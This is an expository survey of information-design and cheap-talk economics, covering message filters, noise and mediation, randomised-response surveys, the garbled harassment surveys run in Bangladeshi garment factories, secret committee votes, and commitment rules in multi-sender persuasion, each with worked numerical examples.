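Whitmeyer proves that with two actions and the best filter, public news never lowers the receiver's average payoff. The sender already knows the state, so the news doesn't change his incentives. A receiver with commitment could therefore keep her old decision rule after any news, and the best filter gives her as high a payoff as commitment does. With three actions, his counterexamples show that news can lower her payoff even with the best filter.

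### When a promise does more than a filter

Opacity and commitment can give the receiver different payoffs once there is a third action, because the receiver can then disobey a recommendation in more than one way. Whitmeyer shows this by adding an action to a game much like the branch example. In the branch example, the new action could be probation, which gives the COO a payoff of 1/2 in either state. Suppose probation is as good as staying open for the manager of a nonviable branch, and as bad as closure for the manager of a viable one.

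The COO could then promise to keep every branch that invests, close half of those that don't, and put the other half on probation. The manager of a nonviable branch still gets 2 whether he invests or not, so he is willing to be honest. Her payoff rises to

2/3 + 1/3 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 11/12.

A filter can't reproduce this, because if it recommended probation, she would know the branch was nonviable and close it. The most she can get from a filter is still 5/6.

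The result can also fail if the receiver cares about the message itself. Whitmeyer's example is a firm that would gain from hiring any applicant but gains more from educated ones. The firm would like to threaten to reject applicants without enough education, so that they study more. But it would want to hire an applicant whatever it learned about them, so a filter can't replace a promise to reject. If the receiver cares only slightly about the message, a filter and a promise remain equivalent, provided that she could gain from a filter if she didn't care about the message at all.

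### Two managers who can collude

Whitmeyer extends the two-action result to any number of senders. A COO who hears from several managers can therefore do as well with a filter as with the best rule she could commit to. If the managers keep each other honest, she may not even need the filter. The example below, which is not from Whitmeyer, adds a second manager to the branch to show when she needs it.

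Both managers know whether the branch is viable. Each makes his own investment and has the payoffs given earlier. The COO sees both investments and keeps the branch open only if both managers invest. (If only one does, she takes it as a bad sign.)

In a viable branch, both managers invest and get 3 each. If either held back, the branch would close and he would get 0. In a nonviable branch, neither invests and each gets 1. A manager who invested alone would not save the branch and would get 0. So honesty is an equilibrium without noise, and the COO gets the full payoff of 1.

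The weakness is that in a nonviable branch, both managers would gain by investing together, because the branch would stay open and each would get 2 instead of 1. If they always do this, they invest in every state, so the COO learns nothing and her payoff is 2/3.

Under the noisy rule for the pair, a middle manager reports "fine" if both invest. Otherwise he reports "bad" half the time and "fine" the other half. The table shows the managers' payoffs in a nonviable branch.

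| Investments | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Neither invests | 1 each | 2 each |
| One invests | 0 for him, 1 for the other | 1 for him, 2 for the other |
| Both invest | 2 each | 2 each |

With noise, the managers gain nothing by investing together. Side payments between them don't help either, because their total is 4 whether both invest or neither does, and only 3 if one does. In a viable branch, both still invest and get 3. The COO keeps all the viable branches and closes half of the nonviable ones, so she gets 5/6, as she did with one manager.

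She should use the noise only if she expects more than half of the pairs to collude. If a fraction λ of pairs would collude, her payoff without noise is 1 − λ/3, because she keeps the nonviable branches of the pairs that do. This is lower than the 5/6 she gets with noise only if λ is above one half. If most pairs act separately, the noise removes information she would have received.

The noise must also be set for the two managers jointly. Suppose the middle manager flagged each non-investment independently with probability 1/2, and the COO closed the branch after any flag. Two honest managers of a nonviable branch would then lose it three quarters of the time and get 1.5 each, so they would go back to investing together, which gives them 2 each. Separate flags remove the gain from collusion only if each has a probability of at most about 29%, so that the chance of at least one flag is at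 most one half.

### When the messages cost nothing

The branch filter depends on a false message lowering the manager's payoff. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk*, prove that when false messages don't directly lower the sender's payoff, and there are one fully informed sender and two actions, no mediator can raise either player's best equilibrium payoff above what direct conversation gives. A message filter is a simple kind of mediator, so it can't help either. With two actions, a mediator can only make the receiver follow the sender's wishes less reliably. If she gains from following them at all, she gains most by following them every time, which the two players can arrange without a mediator.

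With three actions, a mediator can help both the sender and the receiver. In an example from Arieli and colleagues, there are three equally likely states. The sender wants action 1 in state 1, action 2 in state 2 and action 3 in state 3, while the receiver wants actions 2, 3 and 1 respectively. Each gets 1 for their preferred action and 0 otherwise. A mediator asks the sender for the state and then recommends either the sender's preferred action or the receiver's, with equal probability. If the recommendation is action 2, for example, the receiver thinks that states 1 and 2 are equally likely, and no other action would give her more. The sender can't gain by lying, and each gets 1/2. If they talk directly, both get less than 1/2, however long they talk, because the sender could steer any conversation that would otherwise yield 1/2 and get 2/3 for himself.

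Blume and colleagues study noise in the uniform model of cheap talk, in which the sender's preferred action exceeds the receiver's by a fixed bias. In *Noisy talk*, a random message sometimes replaces the one the sender chose. They point out that lost messages can produce the same result, and this version is easier to follow.

With a bias of 0.3 and no noise, the sender can't communicate anything, and the receiver's average squared error is 0.083. If he can send one message or stay silent, and about 13% of messages get lost, then by their formulas he stays silent when the state is below about 0.13 and sends the message otherwise. If the message arrives, the receiver chooses 0.57, the middle of the upper range. If nothing arrives, either the state is low or the message got lost, so she chooses 0.3 instead of the 0.07 she would have chosen without losses.

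This makes the sender willing to stay silent. When the state is 0.1, he wants an action of 0.4, which is closer to 0.3 than to 0.57. If silence led to 0.07, he would send the message instead. With the losses, the receiver's error falls to 0.07.

As in the branch example, the noise makes an unfavourable report less damaging to the sender, but this requires that errors can turn the high message into silence. If they could only turn silence into the high message, no communication would be possible at this bias.

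The gain is smaller at lower biases. With a bias of 0.1, the receiver's error without noise is 0.0308. If one message in 126 is transmitted incorrectly, the sender can distinguish three ranges instead of two, divided at 0.04 and 0.32. Blume and colleagues break the change in error into three parts. The extra detail alone would reduce the error to 0.0280. Transmission errors add about 0.0004, and the receiver has to hedge because she can't tell when an error has occurred, which adds about 0.0015. Her final error is 0.0300.

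In this model, a small enough amount of noise helps both players at every bias between 0 and 1/2, except 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on (1/(2N²) for whole numbers N above 1). When the bias is between 1/4 and 1/2, any amount of noise helps, because no communication is possible without it. With no bias, noise only does harm. The noise doesn't have to affect every message equally. If some messages are reliable enough, the sender can use those for the higher ranges and leave the unreliable ones for the lowest range.

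Blume and colleagues also cite a result by Goltsman and co-authors that no mediator can reduce the receiver's error below b(1 − b)/3, where b is the bias. The right amount of noise reaches this limit. For a bias of 0.1 the limit is 0.03, so the loss rate of one in 126 is the best possible, yet it reduces her error by less than 3%. As shown earlier, her error at this bias is much lower if she delegates the decision to the sender (0.01) or filters what he knows (0.0033). Delegation is a form of commitment, so this is another case with many actions where commitment helps the receiver more than filtering messages does.

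With three or more senders, a message filter can add less to what cheap talk achieves. Arieli and colleagues cite a theorem by Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern which implies that the players can reproduce any mediated equilibrium by exchanging private messages over enough rounds. With two senders, a mediator cannot make all three players better off than they are in every unmediated equilibrium. These results assume that each player deviates alone, so they don't cover the kind of collusion that made noise useful with two managers.

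The receiver's gains also depend on who chooses the noise. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (2023) examines the mediation that is best for the sender and finds that it can leave the receiver with either more or less information than plain cheap talk. In one example with two states and three actions, cheap talk can reveal the state, but the sender's ideal mediator would reveal it only partially.

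Some evidence suggests that people respond to noise as the theory predicts. Whitmeyer cites a laboratory experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim in which mediation led senders to separate more and raised the receivers' payoffs. In their related experiment on noisy survey answers, senders became more truthful, but the information lost to the noise could outweigh the gain.

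## Pooling many reports so that no single one can be read

The middle manager in the branch example protected the sender by holding back half of the bad news, and the COO could not recover it. A receiver who asks many people the same question is in a better position, because she may only need to know how common something is, such as drug use in a college or abuse by supervisors, and not what any one person said. In a large group, the total effect of random errors is almost predictable, so she can subtract it. Noise can therefore make each answer hard to interpret and still leave her with a good estimate of the average.

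### Randomised response

People often lie in surveys about embarrassing or dangerous subjects. The statistician Stanley Warner blamed modesty, fear of seeming bigoted, or "merely a reluctance to confide secrets to strangers" (quoted in *Some Questions on Randomized Response Technique*, 2017). In 1965 he proposed *randomised response*, in which the respondent uses a device such as a coin and the interviewer doesn't see the result (Blair, Imai and Zhou, *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, 2015).

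In one version, the respondent rolls a die in private. On a 1 or 2 she answers the question "Is the sky blue?", and on any other number she answers the sensitive question. If 10% of people have something to admit and everyone follows the instructions, the interviewer hears "yes" from 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 40% of respondents. The interviewer knows that a third of respondents said "yes" to the sky question, so she can work out that (0.4 − 1/3)/(2/3) = 10% have something to admit.

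Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, call this *soft garbling* because the respondent has to supply the noise. In *hard garbling*, the respondent answers the question, and the surveyor's computer changes some of the "no" answers to "yes".

Suppose that 10% of a firm's workers have suffered harassment, but only 2% say so when an interviewer asks them directly. The firm now has a computer turn 20% of the "no" answers into "yes", and tells the workers about it. If they all respond by telling the truth, the computer records a "yes" for 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28% of them. The firm's estimate of the true rate is

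(0.28 − 0.2)/0.8 = 10%.

A recorded "yes" now has only a 0.1/0.28, or 36%, chance of coming from a victim, so nobody can confidently hold it against the worker.

The noise makes the firm's estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is √(0.28 × 0.72/1000)/0.8, or about 1.8 percentage points. It would be 0.95 points if everyone told the truth without any noise, so adding the noise reduces precision as much as losing about 70% of the sample would. The direct question has a standard error of only 0.44 points, but its estimates cluster around 2%, 8 points too low.

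The firm can recover some precision by fixing in advance how many answers the computer will overwrite. If it records "yes" for exactly 200 of the 1,000 workers whatever they say, the estimate depends only on the other 800, and the standard error falls to 1.1 points. Boudreau and colleagues, who call this blocked garbling in their 2022 draft, note that it protects workers less if the data leak. In a team of five with exactly one overwritten answer, for example, two recorded complaints mean at least one is genuine.

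The formula recovers what people meant to say, which may differ from the truth. If half of the victims still say "no", the estimate is 5%.

### When respondents don't follow the instructions

Unlike hard garbling, soft garbling has the weakness of requiring innocent people to say something that sounds like a confession. In the die example, suppose half of the innocent respondents who roll a 1 or 2 say "no" anyway. The interviewer then hears "yes" from only 25% of people, and her formula gives an estimate of −12.5%.

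John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, found this kind of fear in nine experiments. Respondents worried that others would take an innocuous answer for an admission, and randomised response often produced lower estimates than direct questions did. Boudreau and colleagues cite a study by Rosenfeld and co-authors in which the technique did better than direct questions, but also one by Chuang and co-authors in which respondents often ignored the die and gave the least sensitive answer.

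Refusals can also lead to more refusals. If everyone in the die example follows the instructions, someone who says "yes" has a 25% chance of having something to admit. If only one in ten of the innocent people who should say "yes" does so, that chance rises to 77%, which gives those who still comply more reason to refuse.

Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), in *Eliciting private information with noise*, analysed randomised response as a game and tested it in a laboratory. They found many equilibria besides those in which everybody tells the truth. Randomisation made their subjects more truthful, even when a truthful answer made others think worse of them. But the subjects' behaviour best fitted equilibria in which answers are informative and some people still lie. An analyst who assumes full honesty will therefore get the wrong estimate, so Blume, Lai and Lim warn against using the technique naively.

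Their model predicted that randomisation would never reduce the mutual information between the subjects' answers and the truth, but in the experiment randomisation reduced it significantly. This can easily happen with numbers like those in the harassment example. If one victim in five admits the truth when asked directly, garbling 20% of the "no" answers must raise that share to about three in five for each recorded answer to carry as much information as before.

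### Whistleblowers under threat

A person may also keep quiet because someone has threatened them. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) study a principal who relies on a monitor to report an agent's misconduct. The agent can credibly threaten to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes.

If the principal intervenes after every complaint and never otherwise, the agent can keep the monitor silent with a threat he never has to carry out. If she sometimes intervenes without a complaint, he has to punish a monitor who stayed silent, which lowers his payoff from making the threat. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal who responds too strongly to complaints stops receiving them.

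A simplified example shows how the principal can use this. A manager gains 1 from mistreating a worker and loses 10 if the firm investigates him. The worker gains 4 from making an honest complaint. Retaliation lowers the manager's payoff by as much as it lowers the worker's. The firm investigates with probability a after a complaint and b after silence.

Complaining raises the worker's chance of retaliation by a − b, so the manager must threaten to do harm of 4/(a − b) to keep her quiet. Even if she is quiet, he has to carry out the threat with probability b. On average, the threat therefore costs him

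4b/(a − b) = 4/(a/b − 1),

which depends only on the ratio of a to b. The table shows his best choice under four policies.

| Investigations after a complaint | Investigations after silence | The manager's best choice | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Mistreats her and threatens | No |
| 100% | 4% | Mistreats her and threatens | No |
| 4% | 1% | Mistreats her without threatening | Yes |
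| 16% | 4% | Behaves | No |

With rates of 100% and 4%, the threat lowers his payoff by only 0.17. When the firm cuts the first rate to 16%, the threat lowers it by 1.33, which is more than he gains from mistreating her. Without the threat she would complain, and the added risk of an investigation would lower his payoff by 1.2. The firm's weaker response to complaints therefore stops him from mistreating her.

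A firm that only counted complaints couldn't tell the best policy in the table from the worst, since neither produces any. Boudreau and colleagues describe a solution that follows from Chassang and Padró i Miquel's theory. The firm starts with few investigations and adds noise until workers are willing to complain. It then raises both rates in the same proportion, in the example from 4% and 1% to 16% and 4%. The threat costs the manager as much as before, so if complaints stop, the firm can infer that he has changed his behaviour rather than silenced the worker.

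The policy also has a drawback, since the firm investigates 4% of innocent managers. Some workers may also make false complaints. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that a principal can still evaluate her policy from complaints she can't verify, if she accounts for how the policy affects what people report.

### Harassment in Bangladeshi garment factories

Boudreau and colleagues tested hard garbling with one of the largest clothing manufacturers in Bangladesh. About 80% of its workers are women, and more than 90% of its managers are men. Its senior managers suspected that they heard about only a small part of the mistreatment on the factory floor. An earlier survey of garment workers gives some reason to think so. In that survey, 20% of workers said that they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1% said that they had experienced it. (Several people can witness one incident, so this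 gap doesn't measure lying directly.)

The experiment covered 2,245 workers at two denim plants. Interviewers phoned them and told them that senior management would see the results. They then asked each worker whether, in the past year, their line supervisor had threatened them, harassed them physically or harassed them sexually. For each category, the interviewer read out a list of acts and took a single "yes" or "no" for the whole list.

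The researchers randomly varied three features of the survey:

- Some workers answered directly, while others had a 20% chance that the computer would change a "no" to a "yes". The interviewers explained the garbling and checked that workers understood it.
- Some interviewers spent extra time building rapport.
- Some interviewers left out the questions that would identify the worker's production team and supervisor.

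Garbling raised reports in all three categories. The table gives its effect on the share of workers who meant to say "yes", after removing the noise.

| Harassment | Direct questions | Increase with garbling | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 2.1 |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 1.8 |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 1.9 |

In relative terms, reports of threats rose by about 45%, reports of physical harassment by about 290% and reports of sexual harassment by about 270%. The two larger percentages come from very small starting rates, which would fit six workers reporting physical harassment and seven reporting sexual harassment in a comparison group of 394. The increases in percentage points are a better guide, but they are also uncertain. For physical harassment, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 8 percentage points.

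Men's reports of threats rose by 12 points and women's by an insignificant 3, but the difference between the sexes is only weakly significant. Rapport had no clear effect overall, though it may have helped women while discouraging men. Leaving out the team questions made no significant difference, although the 2022 draft reported that it raised reports of physical harassment by 279%.

Because most workers did identify their teams, the researchers could also estimate how harassment was distributed across teams. Suppose the computer changes each "no" independently. A team of seven in which nobody means to complain then has no recorded complaints with probability 0.8⁷, or about 21%. If 6% of all teams of seven have no recorded complaints, then about 6/0.21 = 29% of them have nobody who meant to complain. Dividing by 0.21 multiplies any sampling error by almost five, so the estimate requires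 data from many teams.

The 2022 draft estimated that 17% of workers had experienced some form of harassment, and that more than 80% of nine-person teams had at least one victim. If harassment were distributed randomly among workers, 82% of teams would have a victim. The problem was therefore spread across teams, not confined to a few bad supervisors whom the firm could dismiss. The later analysis likewise finds that most managers harass.

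The experiment can't show that the additional complaints were true, or fully separate the effect of the noise from that of the reassurance that came with it. Interviewers told workers in the garbling group that it was safe to report a problem and that the system protected their answers, but the script for direct questions contained no such promise. Still, building rapport and removing team questions should also have made workers feel safer, and neither had much effect.

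Acting on garbled reports is harder than counting them. At the rate in the table, only about a quarter of the recorded complaints of physical harassment come from workers who meant to complain, so the firm can't fairly punish a supervisor on the basis of one complaint. Boudreau and colleagues also expect behaviour to change if a firm keeps using the system. Managers might threaten harsher retaliation, and workers might accuse innocent supervisors, since garbling protects malicious reports as well as honest ones.

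### Adding up accusations against one person

A firm that wants to punish individuals could instead wait until several people accuse the same manager. An information escrow does this by holding each complaint until another arrives. But according to estimates in the 2022 draft, a team with one victim of physical harassment had only a 13.5% chance of having a second, so an escrow for physical harassment alone would miss most affected teams.

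Adding up accusations can also change who gets abused and who complains. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, consider an abuser whose punishment would be much larger than his gain from abuse. Each offence makes him less willing to risk another, so he tends to limit how many people he abuses. A victim then infers that others probably have nothing to report and that she would be accusing him alone. Someone he hasn't abused infers that others may well have something to report, so she has less to fear from accusing him falsely.

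These inferences discourage true accusations and encourage false ones. As the punishment grows, accusations can become almost uninformative and abuse can become common. Pei and Strulovici propose a lighter punishment as one remedy. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) reaches a similar result for courts that combine accusations to decide whether a defendant committed at least one unspecified offence. Pooling reports to estimate a rate avoids this problem because no individual's punishment depends on the total.

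### Committees that hide their votes

Advisers who don't fear retaliation may still be more informative if the decision-maker can't see their individual votes. In an example from Feddersen and Gradwohl's *Decentralized Advice*, a city manager must decide whether to build a solar plant. She wants to build only if the plant is at least 75% likely to be cost-effective. She consults a committee of experts who would build at 50%, each with some independent evidence.

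Suppose there are 15 experts, the plant is equally likely to be cost-effective or not, and each expert's evidence is right 60% of the time. If all the experts vote according to their evidence and the manager sees the votes, she builds when at least nine are in favour. The plant is 77% likely to be cost-effective if the vote is nine to six in favour, but only 60% likely if it is eight to seven.

One expert's vote therefore matters only if exactly eight of the other 14 are in favour. If his own evidence is unfavourable, the full count is then eight to seven in favour, and he wants the plant. So he votes in favour whatever his evidence is. The others reason the same way, so the manager learns nothing from the votes.

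The experts can't solve this by voting in a subtler way. An expert with unfavourable evidence will vote against the plant only if he thinks it is at most 50% likely to be cost-effective in the cases where his vote matters. His evidence lowered the odds by a factor of 1.5, and favourable evidence would have raised them by the same factor. A vote in favour can therefore bring the manager to odds of at most 1.5² = 2.25, or a probability of 69%. This is below her threshold of 75%, so his vote can't change her decision, though it could if her threshold were 65%.

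Now suppose that the experts vote in private and the committee announces only "build" or "don't build", according to the majority. The experts agree with this rule, so each votes honestly. The majority is right 79% of the time, which is enough for the manager to follow its advice. If she gains 1 from a good plant and loses 3 from a bad one, her expected payoff is 0.07. With visible votes it would be 0, and if she could see the evidence itself it would be 0.16. She would like to know the margin of the vote, but if she could see it, the experts would not vote honestly and she would learn nothing from it.

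Gradwohl and Feddersen (2018) prove in *Persuasion and transparency* that a committee required to be transparent can't tell the decision-maker anything useful unless its preferences are close enough to hers. If their preferences are very close, or if members can prove what they know, transparency is better than secrecy. Secrecy also helps only if the committee knows enough. With seven experts in the example, the majority is right only 71% of the time, so the manager ignores it.

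A second listener can reverse the case for secrecy. Feddersen and Gradwohl add another city with a bolder manager, who would build at 25%. In the example with 15 experts, she builds if at least seven vote in favour. An expert's vote changes the cautious manager's decision if exactly eight of the others vote in favour, and the bolder manager's if exactly six do. An expert with favourable evidence thinks the first case more likely. If he cares equally about both cities, his gain from voting honestly in that case is about three times his loss in the other. The same argument applies in reverse if his evidence is unfavourable, so all the experts can vote honestly in public.

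This works only if the experts vote simultaneously. When the experts have good information, they would still prefer secrecy because it gets both cities to follow the committee's own standard, so the managers would have to insist on transparency.

### Very large groups

Chen (2025), in *Communication with Multiple Senders* (not the Vespa and Wilson paper of the same name), shows that even a very large group can fail badly to reveal the truth when its members' information is noisy. In one application, shareholders hold an advisory vote on an acquisition, and the manager sees the count before she decides. Both sides want to make a good acquisition and avoid a bad one. The acquisition may also be middling, in which case the manager wants it because it would enlarge the company she runs, but the shareholders don't.

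Suppose that 80% of shareholders receive favourable information if the acquisition is good, 50% if it is middling and 20% if it is bad. If 1,000 shareholders voted honestly, about 800, 500 or 200 would vote in favour. The manager would want to go ahead if more than about 350 did. But a single vote changes her decision only when the count is close to 350, and a count that low almost rules out a good acquisition. Knowing this, a shareholder would vote against it even if his own information was favourable.

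Chen considers equilibria in which all senders use the same strategy, and proves that each message carries almost no information when the group is large. Shareholders with unfavourable information always vote against. Those with favourable information nearly always vote against too, and the expected number of votes in favour stays below a fixed limit however many shareholders there are. Giving shareholders more options, such as abstaining or awarding a score, doesn't help in equilibria where better information leads to more favourable messages.

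To work out an example from Chen's conditions, suppose the acquisition is middling with probability 10%, and good or bad with probability 45% each. Shareholders gain 1 from a good acquisition and lose 1 from a middling or bad one. The manager gains 1.5 from a good one and 1 from a middling one, and loses 1 from a bad one. In the most informative equilibrium with a very large number of shareholders, the average number of votes in favour is 6.7 for a good acquisition, 4.2 for a middling one and 1.7 for a bad one. The manager goes ahead if she sees at least four votes in favour. She rejects 10% of the good acquisitions and accepts 9% of the bad ones, whether there are ten thousand shareholders or ten million. With ten thousand, a shareholder with favourable information votes in favour about one time in 1,200.

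Even a tiny chance of a middling acquisition can stop all communication. If everyone knew that the acquisition was either good or bad, a large group could reveal which it was as long as the manager's gain from a good one was less than 16 times her loss from a bad one. With any chance of a middling one, the limit drops to four, so if her gain is between four and 16 times her loss, she learns nothing from the votes in a large enough group.

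A message filter helps here, as it did with the solar plant. Suppose a returning officer announces only whether at least about two thirds of the shareholders voted in favour. The shareholders would choose this cut-off themselves, so they can vote honestly, and the announcement separates good acquisitions from the rest. After a negative announcement, the acquisition is much more likely to be bad than middling, so the manager rejects it. Her expected payoff rises from 0.63 to 0.675. It would be 0.775 if she knew the truth, because she would then accept the middling acquisitions too.

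Chen shows that the manager can get almost all of this if she can commit to a random rule. She would normally use a cut-off of about 350 votes in 1,000 but occasionally use one close to 800, without telling the shareholders when. If a single vote decides the outcome at the high cut-off, the acquisition is almost certainly good. This gives shareholders with favourable information a reason to support it, just as the second city gave the experts a reason to vote honestly. A vote is so much more likely to be decisive at the high cut-off that the manager needs to use it only very rarely.

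## Committing to a randomised response

The judge gained nothing from the prosecutor's investigation, because once she saw the result it was too late to ask for more evidence. She could do better by announcing, before he chooses the investigation, how she will respond to each possible result. He would then have to design the investigation to suit her rule.

### Buying only when certain

*Ex-Ante Design of Persuasion Games* (Gao and Luo, 2023) begins with the sale of a used car that may be good or bad. The buyer gains 1 from buying a good car, loses 1 from buying a bad one, and gets 0 if she doesn't buy. The seller wants a sale whatever the quality. Neither knows the quality, but the seller can order any inspection, and the inspector reports directly to the buyer.

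Suppose 30% of such cars are good. If the buyer simply acts on what she learns, the seller faces the same problem as the prosecutor. He sells 60% of the time and leaves her with an average payoff of 0. If more than half of the cars were good, he would not order an inspection.

If the buyer promises to buy only when she is certain that the car is good, any doubt loses the seller the sale, so he orders a complete inspection. He sells 30% of the time and she gets 0.3, as much as if she had known the quality. The same promise works for any prior. A judge who convicted only when certain would likewise learn the whole truth from the prosecutor and always rule correctly. An information filter can't achieve this, because the seller and the prosecutor each want the same action in every state.

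Keeping the promise doesn't make the buyer worse off as long as the seller responds to it. But if he brought her a car that was 90% likely to be good, she would have to refuse it even though she would rather buy it. A go-between could keep the promise for her by looking at the inspection and telling her only "buy" or "don't buy", much as the middle manager's filter replaced a promise in the branch example. She must not see which inspection the seller ordered, or she might buy after hearing "don't buy".

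### Threatening each sender with his worst outcome

With several senders, Gao and Luo assume that each has his own type, such as the quality of his product, and can run any experiment on it. The types are independent. The receiver's rule may depend on her posteriors but not on which experiments produced them. Her plan is the action she takes, possibly at random, for each combination of types.

Their *grim-trigger principle* is that if any rule can bring about a plan in equilibrium, a very simple one can too. Under that rule, all the senders reveal their types and the receiver follows the plan. If exactly one sender leaves her in doubt about his type, she takes the action that is worst for him given her posterior. Replacing a mild punishment with the harshest one can only make hiding less attractive, and in equilibrium she never has to use it.

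We can therefore test a plan by comparing, at each possible posterior about a sender, the payoff he expects from the plan with the payoff he expects from the receiver's harshest response. If the harshest response is better for him at some posterior, he can design evidence that sometimes leaves her with that posterior and otherwise reveals the truth. Gao and Luo show that it is enough to check finitely many posteriors, namely certain extreme ones at which the action that is worst for him changes.

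The threat is most powerful when one action is worst for the sender whatever his type. For the car seller, that action is a refusal. Gao and Luo prove that the receiver can carry out every plan if and only if each sender has such an action. In the earlier example with a safe, a bold and a selfish action, the selfish one always gives the sender −2, his lowest payoff. If the receiver threatens to take it whenever she is in doubt, the sender reveals the state, and her payoff rises from 1 to 2.

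### When full information is out of reach

The threat is ineffective when different types fear different actions. Gao and Luo give the example of a regulator who decides whether to fine a firm after an audit that the firm commissions. The table lists the regulator's payoff first and the firm's second.

| Firm | Fined | Not fined |
|---|---|---|
| Polluting | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Clean | −c, ε | 0, 0 |

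Let c be the regulator's loss from a wrongful fine, and ε the small positive gain to a clean firm from being fined, perhaps in compensation. A regulator who knew the truth would fine only polluters, which gives each type of firm its worst outcome. She can't guarantee that outcome when she doesn't know the firm's type, because a fine slightly benefits a clean firm. So the firm prefers an audit that reveals nothing. The regulator's best rule ignores audits and fines every firm if the odds of pollution are above c/2, and no firm otherwise.

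Gao and Luo offer this as a partial explanation for the pollution audits that Duflo and co-authors studied in Gujarat, India, where firms chose and paid their own auditors, who never took some of the readings. But the explanation depends heavily on ε. If a clean firm gained nothing from a fine, the regulator could threaten to fine any firm whose audit left doubt, and every firm would reveal the truth. Even with a positive ε, a firm facing this threat gains at most ε by hiding, so a cost of hiding slightly above ε would make it honest. It seems more likely that the audits were uninformative because the regulator couldn't make credible threats.

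When the receiver can't get full information, randomising her response may help her. Suppose a sales manager must post a new salesman to the north, the south or head office. He is suited to either the north or the south, with equal probability. The salesman chooses the aptitude test that could show which, but he would have to work hardest in the territory that suits him.

| Posting | Manager | Salesman |
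|---|---|---|
| The territory that suits him | 1 | 0 |
| The other territory | −1 | 2 |
| Head office | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If she makes no promise, he takes no test, and she sends him to head office and gets 0.5. With no test he expects at least 1 wherever she sends him, so her plan must give him an average of at least 1. She therefore can't get 1, because he would then always get 0. Head office gives him more than 1, so she can promise that if the test is conclusive, she will send him to head office with probability 2/3 and to the territory that suits him with probability 1/3. If it isn't, she will send him to whichever territory is more likely to suit him, which gives him at most 1. He is then willing to take a conclusive test, and she gets 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3. A plan that doesn't randomise, with one fixed posting if the north suits him and one if the south does, gets her no more than the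 0.5 she gets without a promise.

Randomising often helps the receiver for a fairly general reason. If every sender strictly preferred to reveal his type, the receiver could follow her favourite plan a little more often and every sender would still be honest. So under the best plan that keeps the senders honest, some sender must be exactly indifferent, and often only a random plan makes him so. Gao and Luo conclude that for almost all preferences, a receiver who can't get full information gains from randomising. Their audit example is an exception. With one sender, two types and two actions, the receiver never needs to randomise, even if the payoffs change slightly.

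### Two sellers who each know their own product

Competing sellers may also fail to reveal the truth if neither can test the other's product. Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, study two sellers, A and B, whose products are each of high (H) or low (L) quality. Each seller publicly commits to a signalling policy about his own product before observing its quality. The buyer can buy from A, buy from B or buy nothing. She gains 1 from a high-quality product and loses 1 from a low-quality one, while each seller wants only to make the sale.

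Suppose that the four states HH, HL, LH and LL are equally likely, where HL means that A's product is high and B's is low. The buyer can't get more than 3/4, because in state LL there is nothing worth buying.

Suppose she acts on her posterior in the obvious way. She buys the product that is more likely to be high, provided that its probability is at least 1/2. If the two are tied, she chooses A with probability p. If both sellers are truthful, A sells in state HL and in a share p of HH, so his chance of a sale is

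1/4 + p/4 = (1 + p)/4.

If A instead says "high" whatever his quality, the buyer learns nothing about his product and believes it is high with probability 1/2. The buyer then buys from A whenever B's product is low, so A's chance of a sale is 1/2. This is better for A than telling the truth for every p below 1. When p is 1, B never wins a tie, and B can raise his chance of a sale from 1/4 to 1/2 by always saying "high". So truth-telling is not an equilibrium for any p.

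A seller who exaggerates loses the ties in which both products are high, since his rival's proof is then stronger than his. If such ties are common enough, this loss deters him from exaggerating. Teja and colleagues show that truth-telling is an equilibrium under this rule exactly when p Pr(HH) ≥ Pr(HL) and (1 − p) Pr(HH) ≥ Pr(LH), where Pr denotes the prior probability. Some p satisfies both conditions only if HH is at least as likely as HL and LH together. No p does when the states are equally likely, because HH is then only half as likely as the other two together.

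If the buyer can commit, she can get the truth for any prior that gives every state a positive probability. Let μ be her posterior, and let her buy from A and B with probabilities

f_A = p·μ(HH) + μ(HL) and f_B = (1 − p)·μ(HH) + μ(LH).

With the remaining probability, μ(LL), she buys nothing. She thus draws one of the four states at random from her posterior and acts as if it were the true one.

The proof needs only the fact that posteriors average to the prior. Write μ₀ for the prior. Whatever the sellers' policies, the average of μ(HH) is μ₀(HH) and the average of μ(HL) is μ₀(HL). A's overall chance of a sale is therefore always

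p·μ₀(HH) + μ₀(HL).

Nothing he says can change this number, so he can't gain by departing from the truth, and neither can B. When both are truthful, the buyer knows the state, so she buys a high-quality product whenever there is one. Her payoff is μ₀(HH) + μ₀(HL) + μ₀(LH), which is 3/4 here and the most any rule could give her.

The same rule works for any number of sellers. The buyer draws a state from her posterior and picks at random among the sellers whose products are high in that state. With ten independent sellers, each equally likely to have a high or a low product, she gets about 99.9% of the gain from a good purchase.

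### Indifferent sellers and imperfect evidence

The proof also shows a weakness of the rule. A seller's chance of a sale is the same whatever he says, so he has no reason to prefer telling the truth to lying. It is also an equilibrium for both sellers to stay silent, in which case the buyer picks products blindly and her average payoff is 0. Teja and colleagues acknowledge that truth-telling need not be the only equilibrium.

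The buyer can give the sellers a definite reason to be truthful by adapting the used-car promise. She promises to buy only a product that is certain to be high quality, and to toss a coin if both products qualify. A seller then makes a sale only if he has proved his quality, so he does best to prove high quality whenever he has it, whatever his rival does. If proof is possible, she gets her 3/4 in the only equilibrium.

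The certainty rule fails when even the best tests are imperfect, however. Suppose the best test of either product is right 95% of the time. Even if a seller hides nothing, the buyer's posterior for his product is then 0.95 or 0.05, with equal probability. Under the certainty rule she never buys, so her payoff is 0.

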